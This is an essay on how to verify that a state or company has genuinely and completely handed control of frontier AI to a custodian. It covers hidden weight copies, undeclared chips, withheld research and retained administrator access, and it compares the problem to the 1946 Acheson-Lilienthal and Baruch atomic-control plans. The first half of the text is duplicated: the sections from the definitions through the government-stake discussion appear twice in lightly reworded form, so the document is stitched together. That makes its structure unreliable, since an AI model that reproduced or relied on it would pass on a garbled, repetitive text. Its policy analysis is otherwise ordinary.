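# Verifying that a transfer of control over frontier AI is genuine and complete

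## What is handed over, and what could be kept back

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In a transfer of control, a state or company (the handing-over party) gives its frontier systems, and the means to run and improve them, to a custodian, which may be a government, a consortium or an international agency. A verifier is anyone who checks the transfer, whether the custodian itself, a rival state or an inspectorate. As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet made a complete transfer of this kind, though the American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership was a precursor.

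Most ideas about how to check whether a handover is genuine and complete come from work on treaties. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which the member states of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. They call the side that has to demonstrate compliance the Prover and the side that judges the evidence the Verifier. In a handover, the Prover is the old owner, who has to show that what it delivered is real and that it kept nothing back.

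### What control consists of

A trained model is made up of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored as files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the files leaves the original unchanged, so nothing is missing after a theft or a secret duplication. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

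The second part is compute, the chips and machine time used to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Harack and colleagues think compute is easier to control than the other main inputs, data and algorithms, because it is physical. A chip can only be in one place at a time, and somebody had to make it and ship it.

The developer also holds data and code: the text, images and records it trains on, the programs that do the training, and the programs that serve the finished model to users. A custodian with the weights but no training code could run the model it received but would have trouble building the next one. Research knowledge overlaps with the data and code. It includes unpublished methods and records of failed experiments, which save a newcomer from repeating them. Some of this knowledge is in documents, but much of it is in people's heads.

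That makes the staff part of the system too, but a company can't guarantee their transfer. Even if it assigns their employment contracts to a new owner, they can resign the next day.

The last category is credentials, which are the passwords, cryptographic keys and administrator accounts people use to start, stop, copy and alter the system. They are easy to overlook because they are so small, and they are also scattered. If a developer rents its data centres, the cloud company has its own administrator accounts and may not be a party to the deal.

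### Genuine and complete

A transfer is genuine if the delivered system is what the party handing it over says it is and the custodian alone controls it. A transfer is complete if that party has kept back nothing that the agreement covers. These conditions are easy to confuse, so here are two invented cases that show the difference.

In one hypothetical case, a company delivers its best model to a government agency. The agency tests it, finds that it is the real model, and installs it on machines that only agency staff can reach. But the week before the handover, an engineer acting on orders copied the weights to a drive, which is now in a safe abroad. The transfer is genuine because the agency has the real model and sole access to the installed copy, but it is incomplete because another copy remains outside the agency's control.

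In the other, the transfer is complete but not genuine. The company delivers everything. The safe is empty, the chips are in the agency's building and the research notebooks are in its archive. But one old administrator account still works, and a former executive can log in with it to use the model, change it or switch it off.

The two failures need different remedies. Replacing every key and password would shut out the former executive, if the agency found all the accounts, but it would do nothing about the drive in the safe.

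Completeness also depends on what the agreement covers. Training a large model produces a series of saved intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Developers also make specialised variants of the finished model, and smaller models trained to imitate it. If the agreement covers only the finished model, the old owner could keep a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, which would be nearly as capable, and use it to compete with the custodian without breaking any promise.

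Harack and colleagues discuss a similar problem in deals where states share AI knowledge with each other, and one check they consider is whether the shared knowledge is authentic and complete. But their main worry is about the receiving state, whereas in a transfer of control the suspicion falls on the giver. They expect the limiting factor in sharing deals to be whether the receiving state can show that it will not use the knowledge or resources against the sender.

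### A true list and a full list

A serious handover would begin with a declaration, in which the party giving up control lists its models, chips, sites and research. The declaration is correct if everything on it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

Checking that a declaration is correct is laborious but finite. If it lists twelve data centres, inspectors can visit all twelve and count the chips. If each centre has the stated number, the declaration's chip counts are correct.

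To check that a declaration is complete, inspectors have to look for what is not on the list, which could be anywhere in the world. Finding one undeclared data centre proves the declaration incomplete, but searching any number of sites and finding nothing doesn't prove it complete. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims and list it among the basic challenges of verifying AI agreements. It is hardest on an honest party, which has no way to prove that it is hiding nothing.

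A clean search still counts for something, and a little probability shows how much. Let *p* be the verifier's initial estimate of the chance that something is hidden, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. If the search turns up nothing, the chance that something is hidden falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Take *p* as 20%, purely for illustration. A search that would catch a hidden item nine times in ten brings the suspicion down to about 2.4%. A search that would catch it one time in ten leaves it at about 18%, so the verifier has spent a lot of effort to learn almost nothing. A hidden building full of chips draws power and gives off heat, and *d* may be respectable. For a drive in a safe, *d* is close to zero, and clean searches barely move the estimate however many of them there are. (Repeating a search also helps less than one would hope, because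 the second search tends to miss whatever the first one missed, for the same reasons.)

The verifier can raise *d* by using several methods that fail in different ways. Harack and colleagues separate unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations, from cooperative ones, in which the Prover takes an active part. Unilateral methods can give a rough picture of a country's investment in compute and power supply, but they do not reliably show what the machines are computing. The verifier needs the Prover's help to establish that.

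A party that promises a complete transfer of its frontier AI also promises not to run it anywhere else. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify the sharing of AI chips today, so long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about what data centres compute. If they are right, verifiers could check the delivery now, but checking that the party no longer runs frontier AI would require equipment that nobody has installed yet.

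### The four things that can be kept back

The six parts of control reduce to four things worth hiding: copies, chips, research and access.

A retained copy is a set of model weights that the party handing over control secretly keeps. Of the things that could be kept back, it is the easiest to hide, and it gives its holder a finished model immediately. It needs chips to run, but the holder can rent computing time from data centres instead of owning chips. Governments already treat such rentals as a gap in chip controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

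Undeclared chips, by contrast, are bulky and traceable. They contain no model on their own, but their owner can use them to run a hidden copy or train a new model. Two of Harack and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic assumptions are relevant here. One is that developers will be able to spread training over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case the hidden chips could be divided among many modest buildings. The other is that algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same number of chips yields a more capable model each year, and a hidden stock too small to matter at the handover might matter later.

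Withheld research makes that second assumption dangerous, particularly for the custodian. Suppose the old owner had found a way to train models with much less compute and left it out of the declaration. The custodian would then underestimate what a given number of chips could train. Data and training code also belong in this category, as do the staff, who take their knowledge of the research with them when they leave, whether or not anyone intends it. Staff are also the people most likely to know what is missing from the declaration.

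Retained access is a hidden means of using, steering or disabling a system after its handover. The simplest example is a forgotten administrator account. Unlike the other three things that could be kept back, retained access doesn't require the old owner to have chips, a drive or a secret laboratory, because the system runs on the custodian's machines. Any evidence of it is therefore on the custodian's own premises, whereas evidence of the other three could be anywhere.

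### Who has to be convinced

In a handover from a company to its own government, the government is both custodian and main verifier. It can search offices, compel testimony and prosecute people who lie, which no treaty inspector can do. It is weaker at checking the company's foreign subsidiaries, and it has few people who understand the system, most of whom worked for the company until recently. Foreign governments will be watching too, but they will care less about whether the company kept a copy than about how the government intends to use the system.

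When a state hands over control to an international body, it has to convince rival states as well as the body's own staff that the transfer is genuine and complete. Each rival will suspect that the state's intelligence services or favoured companies have kept something, and nobody has the legal power to search for it. If several states hand over at once, each is both Prover and Verifier. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as highly verifiable even today, because joint institutions generally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pool. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched core state interests. This is encouraging for resources in the pool, but it doesn't assure members that nothing was kept out.

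A state also cannot declare what it does not know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, made a similar point to the American broadcaster VOA about a channel for Washington and Beijing to warn each other of AI accidents. He said each would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. A handover to an international body is a much larger undertaking and would need at least as much reporting, because each government would first have to get a full account from its own developers.

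In a transfer between companies, such as a sale, the buyer is the one who needs convincing. If the seller kept a copy, the buyer can sue for breach of contract, and a court can put a price on the lost commercial advantage. The buyer can therefore accept a fair amount of doubt and insure against the remaining risk. Governments that fear a rival's secret system have no such fallback, so treaty negotiators speak of "effective verification", the ability to detect a serious violation in time to respond.

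### A government stake as a test case

Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about ownership, which is a good test of the definition. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies outright, but that nationalisation in a looser sense has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. He cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake.

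Such a deal transfers a claim on part of the profits but leaves every part of control where it was. The weights are on the same servers, the same engineers report to the same managers, and every password still works. This is deliberate in the version that Kalash prefers, in which a separate public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights capped or suspended, and the government would get no special power to direct what the models produce. By the definition above, this is not a transfer of control, and a verifier would have only the share register to inspect.

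A larger stake is harder to classify. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the public 50% of every "systemically important" company in the AI supply chain, to fund an annual payment to every American. If half the shares came with half the votes, the government could probably shape the board, which can order staff to hand over the keys. I would call that a route to control rather than control itself, because the keys don't change hands until the board gives the order and the staff obey it.

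## What is handed over, and what could be kept back

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In a transfer of control, a state or company (the handing-over party) gives its most capable systems, and the means to run and improve them, to a custodian. The custodian may be a government, a consortium or an international agency. A verifier is anyone who checks the transfer, whether the custodian itself, a rival state or an inspectorate. No complete transfer is publicly known, though the American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership was a precursor to the idea.

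Much of the thinking about how to check a handover comes from work on treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the member states of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The Prover is the side that has to demonstrate compliance, and the Verifier is the side that judges the evidence. In a handover, the Prover is the old owner, who has to show that the delivered system is real and that they have kept nothing back.

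### What control consists of

A trained model is made up of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored as files. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the files leaves the originals unchanged, so nothing is missing after someone secretly makes a copy. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

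Compute means the chips and machine time used to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Harack and colleagues think compute is easier to control than the other main inputs, data and algorithms, because it is a physical asset. A chip can only be in one place at a time, and somebody had to make and ship it.

The handover also covers data and code. The data are the text, images and records that a developer trains on, and the code is the programs that train models and serve them to users. A custodian with weights but no training code could run the model it received, but would have trouble building the next one. Research knowledge overlaps with the data and code. It includes unpublished methods and records of failed experiments, which save a newcomer from repeating them. Some of this knowledge is in documents, but a good deal of it is in people's heads.

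That makes the staff part of the system too, but a company can't force them to work for the new owner. It can assign their employment contracts, but they can resign the next day.

The last item is the credentials, which are the passwords, cryptographic keys and administrator accounts that people use to start, stop, copy and alter the system. They are scattered and easy to overlook. If a developer rents its data centres, the cloud company has its own administrator accounts and may not be a party to the deal.

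### Genuine and complete

A transfer is genuine if the delivered system is what the party handing it over says it is and the custodian alone controls it. It is complete if that party has kept back nothing that the agreement covers. These two properties are easy to confuse, so the two invented cases below illustrate the difference.

In one hypothetical case, a company delivers its best model to a government agency. The agency tests it, confirms that it is the real model, and installs it on machines that only agency staff can reach. But the week before, an engineer acting on orders copied the weights to a drive, which is now in a safe abroad. The transfer is genuine because the agency has the real model and sole access to the installed copy, but it is incomplete because another copy exists outside the agency's control.

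A transfer can be complete without being genuine. Suppose a company delivers everything, and its chips are now in the agency's building and its research notebooks in the agency's archive. However, one old administrator account still works, and a former executive can log in to use the model, change it or switch it off.

The two failures need different remedies. Replacing every key and password would shut out the former executive, if the agency found all the accounts, but it would do nothing about the drive in the safe.

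Whether the transfer is complete also depends on what the agreement covers. Training a large model produces a series of saved intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Developers also make specialised variants of the finished model, and smaller models that imitate it. If the agreement covers only the flagship model, the old owner could keep a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, nearly as capable as the final version, and compete with the custodian without breaking any promise.

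Harack and colleagues consider a similar check for states that share AI knowledge with each other, which is whether the shared knowledge is authentic and complete. But they expect the limiting factor in such deals to be whether the receiving state can show that it will not use the knowledge against the sender, whereas in a transfer of control the giver is the one under suspicion.

### A true list and a full list

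Any serious handover would begin with a declaration in which the party giving up control lists its models, chips, sites and research. The declaration is correct if everything on it is true, and complete if nothing is missing.

Checking that a declaration is correct is laborious but finite. If it lists twelve data centres, inspectors can visit all twelve and count the chips. If each one holds the stated number, the declaration's chip counts are correct.

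To check that the declaration is complete, inspectors have to look for undeclared items anywhere in the world. Finding a single undeclared data centre would prove it incomplete, but no number of searches that find nothing can prove it complete. Harack and colleagues list this among the basic challenges of verifying AI agreements and call it an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. It falls hardest on an honest party, which cannot prove that it is hiding nothing.

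A clean search still counts for something, and a little probability shows how much. Let *p* be the verifier's initial estimate of the chance that something is hidden, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. If the search turns up nothing, the chance that something is hidden falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p*, the initial suspicion that something is hidden, is 20%. If a search has a 90% chance of catching a hidden item and finds nothing, the suspicion falls to about 2.4%. If the chance is only 10%, the suspicion stays at about 18%, and the verifier has learned almost nothing for a lot of effort. That chance, *d*, may be fairly high for a building full of chips, which draws power and gives off heat, but it is close to zero for a drive in a safe. Repeating the search helps less than one would hope, because the second search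 tends to miss whatever the first one missed, for the same reasons.

The verifier can raise *d* by combining methods that fail in different ways. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations, from cooperative ones, in which the Prover actively participates. Unilateral methods can give a rough picture of a country's investment in compute and power supply, but they do not reliably show what the machines are computing. The verifier needs the Prover's help to establish that.

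A party that promises to hand over frontier AI completely must also not run it anywhere else. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify the sharing of AI chips today, so long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about what data centres compute. If they are right, verifiers could check the delivery now, but checking that the party isn't still running frontier AI elsewhere would require equipment that data centres do not yet have.

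### The four things that can be kept back

The parts of control reduce to four things worth hiding: copies, chips, research and access.

A retained copy is a copy of model weights that the party handing over control secretly keeps. Of the things that could be kept back, it is the easiest to hide, and it gives its holder a finished model immediately. The model can't run without chips, but the holder can rent time on them from data centres. The US government is already concerned about rented computing power in another setting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

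Undeclared chips are bulky and traceable, and they contain no model on their own, but their owner can use them to run a hidden copy or train something new. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case the hidden chips could sit in many modest buildings rather than one enormous one. They also assume, again pessimistically, that algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same number of chips yields a more capable model each year. A hidden stock too small to matter on the day of the handover might therefore matter later.

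Withheld research would make the custodian's position worse. If the old owner had found a way to train models with much less compute and left it out of the declaration, the custodian would underestimate what a given number of chips could train. This category also includes data, training code and staff, who take their knowledge of the research with them when they leave, whether or not anyone intends it. Staff are also the people most likely to know what is missing from the declaration.

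Retained access is a hidden means of using, steering or disabling a system after its handover. The simplest example is a forgotten administrator account. The old owner needs no chips, drive or secret laboratory, because the system runs on the custodian's machines. Much of the evidence, if there is any, is therefore on the custodian's premises, whereas a hidden copy, chip or notebook could be anywhere.

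### Who has to be convinced

When a company hands over control to its own government, the government is both the custodian and the main verifier. It can search offices, compel testimony and prosecute people who lie, which no treaty inspector can do. It is weaker at checking the company's foreign subsidiaries, and it has too few people who understand the system, most of whom worked for the company until recently. Foreign governments will also be watching, and they may care more about what the government plans to do with the system than about whether the company kept a copy.

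When a state hands over control of frontier AI to an international body, it has to convince rival states as well as the body's own staff that it has handed over everything. Each rival will suspect that the state's intelligence services or favoured companies have kept something, and nobody has the legal power to search for it. If several states hand over control at once, each is both Prover and Verifier. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as highly verifiable even today, because joint institutions tend to give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pool. They mention the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched core state interests. This is encouraging for the resources that are pooled, but it gives no assurance that a state hasn't kept others back.

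A state also cannot declare what it does not know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that before Washington and Beijing could set up a channel to warn each other of AI accidents, each would need a domestic system that obliges companies to report serious incidents. A handover to an international body is a much larger undertaking and would need at least the same kind of reporting system.

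When control passes between companies, as in a sale, the buyer needs to be convinced that the transfer is complete. If the seller kept a copy, the buyer can sue for damages under the contract. A court can put a price on the lost commercial advantage, so the buyer can tolerate a fair amount of doubt. Governments that fear a rival's secret system have no such remedy. They need what arms controllers call effective verification, which means detecting a serious violation in time to respond to it.

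### A government stake as a test case

Much of the public debate in 2026 has been about ownership, so ownership is a good test of the definition. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that outright seizure of AI companies is unlikely in most democracies, but that nationalisation in a looser sense has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. One example is a report that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake.

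After such a deal, the weights are on the same servers, the same engineers report to the same managers, and every password still works. Only a claim on part of the profits has moved. This is deliberate in the version Kalash prefers, where a separate public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights capped or suspended, and the government would get no special power to direct what the models produce. Such an arrangement transfers no control, and a verifier would have only the share register to inspect.

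A larger stake is harder to classify. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company in the AI supply chain, to pay every American an annual sum. If half the shares came with half the votes, the government could probably shape the board, which could order staff to surrender the keys. The stake would then be a route to control, but the keys would stay where they were until someone gave that order and the staff obeyed it.

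Control can also change hands without the profits doing so. In an emergency, a government could put the weights under guard and leave every shareholder's dividend untouched. A minor item in Kalash's proposals also comes closer to a transfer of control than the shares do. In return for public support, the state could negotiate escrow arrangements for safety documentation or essential model infrastructure, so the company would no longer have sole possession of some working parts of the system.

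### The position in late 2026

The agreements that governments reached in the autumn of 2026 fall well short of a handover. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September on internal controls and outside auditors, which are ways of supervising a company that keeps its systems.

The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

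The published plans for the November round do not include verifying a handover. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of testing advanced models before release, preserving human control and reporting serious incidents. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested a common grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for other countries. It came closest to enforcement when it said the two sides should settle what happens when one of them fails to report.

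Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details about their content or timing, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

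UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had confirmed a session of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It remains unclear whether the session took place. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called any kind of arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

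## Owning the dangerous activity instead of inspecting it

In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, the US State Department published its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), a plan to hand the dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international agency. The department released it as a basis for discussion and not as policy. Secretary of State James Byrnes had asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior department official, to work out what the United States should propose at the United Nations. Five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, gave the committee technical advice. Their main author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, according to the lecture notes in Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021).

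The plan failed as diplomacy, but the argument behind it is about what inspectors can find out, and parts of that argument apply to any technology with both peaceful and military uses.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants set out to design an inspection system but ended up rejecting the idea. Their text, now online as Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, starts from the fact that peaceful and military atomic work are nearly identical for most of the process. A reactor that makes plutonium for power stations also makes it for bombs. If a treaty lets nations run such reactors and only forbids them to put the plutonium in weapons, inspectors have to work out what each owner intends at every stage from the mine onwards.

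The consultants cited an estimate that inspecting a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check employees of every rank as well as the meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

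Their main objection was political, though. Inspectors who question a country's citizens are openly doubting its word. And a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start its own secret programme, even if it signed the treaty in good faith. The consultants concluded that no amount of technical skill could make an inspection system work amid this rivalry, but they still wanted inspection as part of a larger scheme.

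### Possession as the violation

Their solution was to let only an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, carry out the dangerous activities. It would own the mines, plants and stockpiles.

If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has learned very little and has to follow the ore to see where it goes. But any other mine is a violation from the day it opens if only the Authority may mine. The consultants called such a mine a "red light" because nobody has to wait for evidence of what the ore is for. They treated plutonium reactors the same way, so anyone but the Authority who began to build one would be breaking the law, whatever its stated purpose.

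This makes a discovery easy to interpret, but not necessarily likely. To argue that discovery was likely, the consultants relied mostly on the size of a bomb programme. In their chapter on the Authority's functions, they admitted that camouflage or a remote location could make a single site much harder to detect. But a country would need a mine, a refinery, a reactor or enrichment plant, and a weapons factory, and they thought it impossible to hide the whole effort. They also thought a prohibited operation would be far easier to spot than the misuse of a lawful one. The Authority would know where to look because it would know the world's uranium geology better than any government did. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to let the Authority in.

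### Why the agency has to do the work itself

In 1946 the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used a lot of electricity, so anyone searching for a secret plant knew what to look for. The consultants thought this would probably always be true, but warned that no physical law required it. If someone learned to enrich uranium in a small building, an agency that only did policing would keep looking for large plants.

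So the consultants wanted the Authority to run reactors, prospect for ore and even do research on atomic explosives. Many of its inspectors would be working engineers, who would hear of new methods early. The consultants also expected development work to attract better staff than policing would, and they compared the likely recruits of a pure enforcement agency to the men who had joined the Prohibition squads.

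An owner can also design its operations to be easy to check, whereas an outside inspector has to work with whatever the operator has built. The Authority might leave an ore deposit in the ground because the output would be hard to audit, or choose an enrichment method because it is easier to audit than another.

### Safe, dangerous and denatured

The consultants did not want the Authority to own everything, because they thought a total monopoly would cause some of the same irritation and deceit as inspection. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and turning either into a weapon. They classified activities as follows.

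| Activity | Who may do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone | No contribution to a bomb |
| Running small reactors on denatured fuel | Nations and private bodies, under licence | Too little material, and too little power to make more |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Nations and private bodies, under supervision | Two or three years from diverting the fuel to a few bombs |
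| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Running plutonium reactors and separation plants | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Turns the material into a weapon |

Both kinds of safe reactor depend on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element so that it is unfit for a bomb but still works in a reactor. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so removing the added one takes a large separation plant. The consultants wrote that nobody could make an effective bomb from denatured material by the methods then known, but that new discoveries might change this.

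Within weeks, the scientists who had advised on the report worried that it had overstated the importance of denaturing. On 9 April the State Department issued a press release, which Nuclear Policy 101 quotes, warning that denaturing would not always prevent bomb-making. A country that had to build a separation plant would need one to three years to process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had a hidden plant, the delay might be only months.

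The claim about plutonium held up less well than the claim about uranium. The isotopes that build up in power-reactor fuel tend to set off a simple bomb too early, but American tests in the late 1940s proved designs that could overcome the problem. According to Nuclear Policy 101, power-reactor plutonium can be made into weapons with a yield of several kilotons or more. *The Baruch Plan*, Leneice Wu's 1972 study for the US Congress, noted that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice after 25 years. Low-enriched uranium, however, does need further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

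This apparent property of plutonium therefore partly reflected how much bomb designers knew in 1946. The consultants had at least warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move, and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

### Warning time

The consultants set six criteria for any plan, and two of them concerned failure. Danger signals had to come early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. And if the plan collapsed, a country such as the United States had to be secure relative to any other.

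The consultants relied on the slowness of bomb-making to meet both. They assumed the Authority could not defend its plants against the host country, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The Authority would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have their own. Everyone would notice the seizure at once. In their chapter on organisation, the consultants estimated that the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep as little bomb-ready material as it could.

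### Handing over in stages

The United States would be giving up a monopoly, and several of Acheson's colleagues did not want it to do so in exchange for only a promise. According to Wu, the consultants had at first left out a timetable because they feared that including one would imply distrust of other nations. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leading wartime science administrators, pressed for a transfer in stages, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. Bush pointed out that America had sent its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so handing over everything at once would leave the Soviets ahead.

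The consultants then added a section in which the Authority's first job is to survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. Nations would negotiate the timetable for transferring the rest, including the American bomb plants, the stockpiles and Los Alamos. If the effort collapsed halfway, the United States would still have plants on its own soil.

Knowledge would also be handed over in steps. Diplomats would get enough theory to negotiate, and the Authority would get everything known about a field when it was ready to start work there. Weapons research could wait until a late stage. But the consultants wanted even the first release to be full enough for other delegations to recognise "that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld".

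That is the problem of checking that a declaration is complete. The consultants proposed educating the verifier, since someone who understands a whole field can notice a gap in what they have been told. This works for gaps in a familiar subject but is much weaker against a discovery that nobody outside suspects.

Their own report shows the difficulty. Wu points out that the consultants barred thorium from the safe reactors without saying why, because it was still secret in 1946 that neutrons turn thorium into uranium-233, which is fissile. An attentive reader could have guessed the reason, since the consultants also said that a reactor containing no uranium or thorium beyond its fuel makes no new fissile material. Later that year, the Soviet representative on the UN's scientific committee called the information available to the committee "limited and incomplete".

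### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before he spoke there on 14 June 1946. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, so he asked only for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with controls that would vary from place to place. He put more weight on inspectors' freedom of access and less on combining inspection with development work.

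His largest addition was penalties for violators, which no veto in the Security Council could block. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable. They saw the plan as a way to give warning and thought absolute security was unattainable. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Nations would first ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months of ratifying the ban, and then set up a system of control. Each country would enforce the ban through its own laws. Gromyko refused to give up the veto, and in 1947 he called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority meddle in a country's internal affairs.

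Each side had a reason to want the other to go first. Bertrand Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?*, his 1986 account of the talks, recalls that the uranium survey would have brought foreign staff into the Soviet Union long before the United States had to give up a bomb. The Soviet government relied on keeping its factories' locations secret for protection against atomic attack, and it could not restore that secrecy once foreigners had seen them. The United States was shrinking its conventional forces and relying on the bomb, so it wanted to see inside the Soviet Union before disarming. It promised to destroy its bombs once effective safeguards existed, but never said when that would be. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets also complained that the talks could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others.

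The Soviet leaders may not have wanted an agreement much, if at all. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that a deal was possible or desirable, according to the introduction to the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Eve 1946. Six days later the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

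In June 1947 Gromyko went further, proposing that nations keep their mines and plants while an international commission inspected them periodically and could investigate suspected violations. The majority rejected this in April 1948, partly because it provided no effective way to find secret sites. Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser, helped write the rejection and later wondered whether they had missed a unique chance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 uses much the same method, and 127 states without nuclear weapons had joined it by early 1986.

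This counts against the consultants' claim that inspection of national plants offers no prospect of security. It doesn't refute the claim, because the consultants expected rivalry to make inspection fail, and the treaty lets the main nuclear rivals keep their bombs.

### The same argument applied to AI

The case against relying on inspection applies well to AI, because a data centre that serves customers can also train a secret model, and verifiers cannot yet reliably tell which it is doing. Suppose a treaty gave one custodian the sole right to hold frontier weights and to run clusters (groups of linked chips) above a certain size. Inspectors could then establish a violation by finding an undeclared cluster above that size, without knowing what it was computing, or by finding frontier weights on a former developer's server, without proving that the developer had run them.

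The rule needs a size limit because AI chips are already in ordinary use in many countries. In 1946 the United States owned the only atomic plants of industrial size, so a ban on national ownership would have closed very few doors elsewhere. A ban on possessing AI chips would turn a great many lawful owners into violators overnight. But with a limit, an evader can split its chips among clusters that each fall below it, and inspectors are back to asking what the machines are doing and whether they are working together. (New chips are easier to follow than old ones, since few factories make them.)

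A limit on cluster size could also become outdated, as denaturing did, because better algorithms would make clusters below the limit dangerous.

Nobody opens a uranium mine by accident, so the consultants could treat one as a sign of warlike purpose. A copy of a model's weights, however, might be on a forgotten backup tape. Possessing it would still be a violation, but the custodian would not know whether anyone had meant to keep it. A treaty could allow late declarations without penalty for a few months, which would clear up many of the honest mistakes and make anything inspectors found afterwards more suspicious.

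The consultants were confident that someone would notice a secret bomb programme because it would need a long chain of large installations. This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A country training a new frontier model in secret would also need large resources, including many chips, a large power supply and specialist staff. But a country that had kept a copy of an existing model would not need most of this, because the model was trained openly before the handover.

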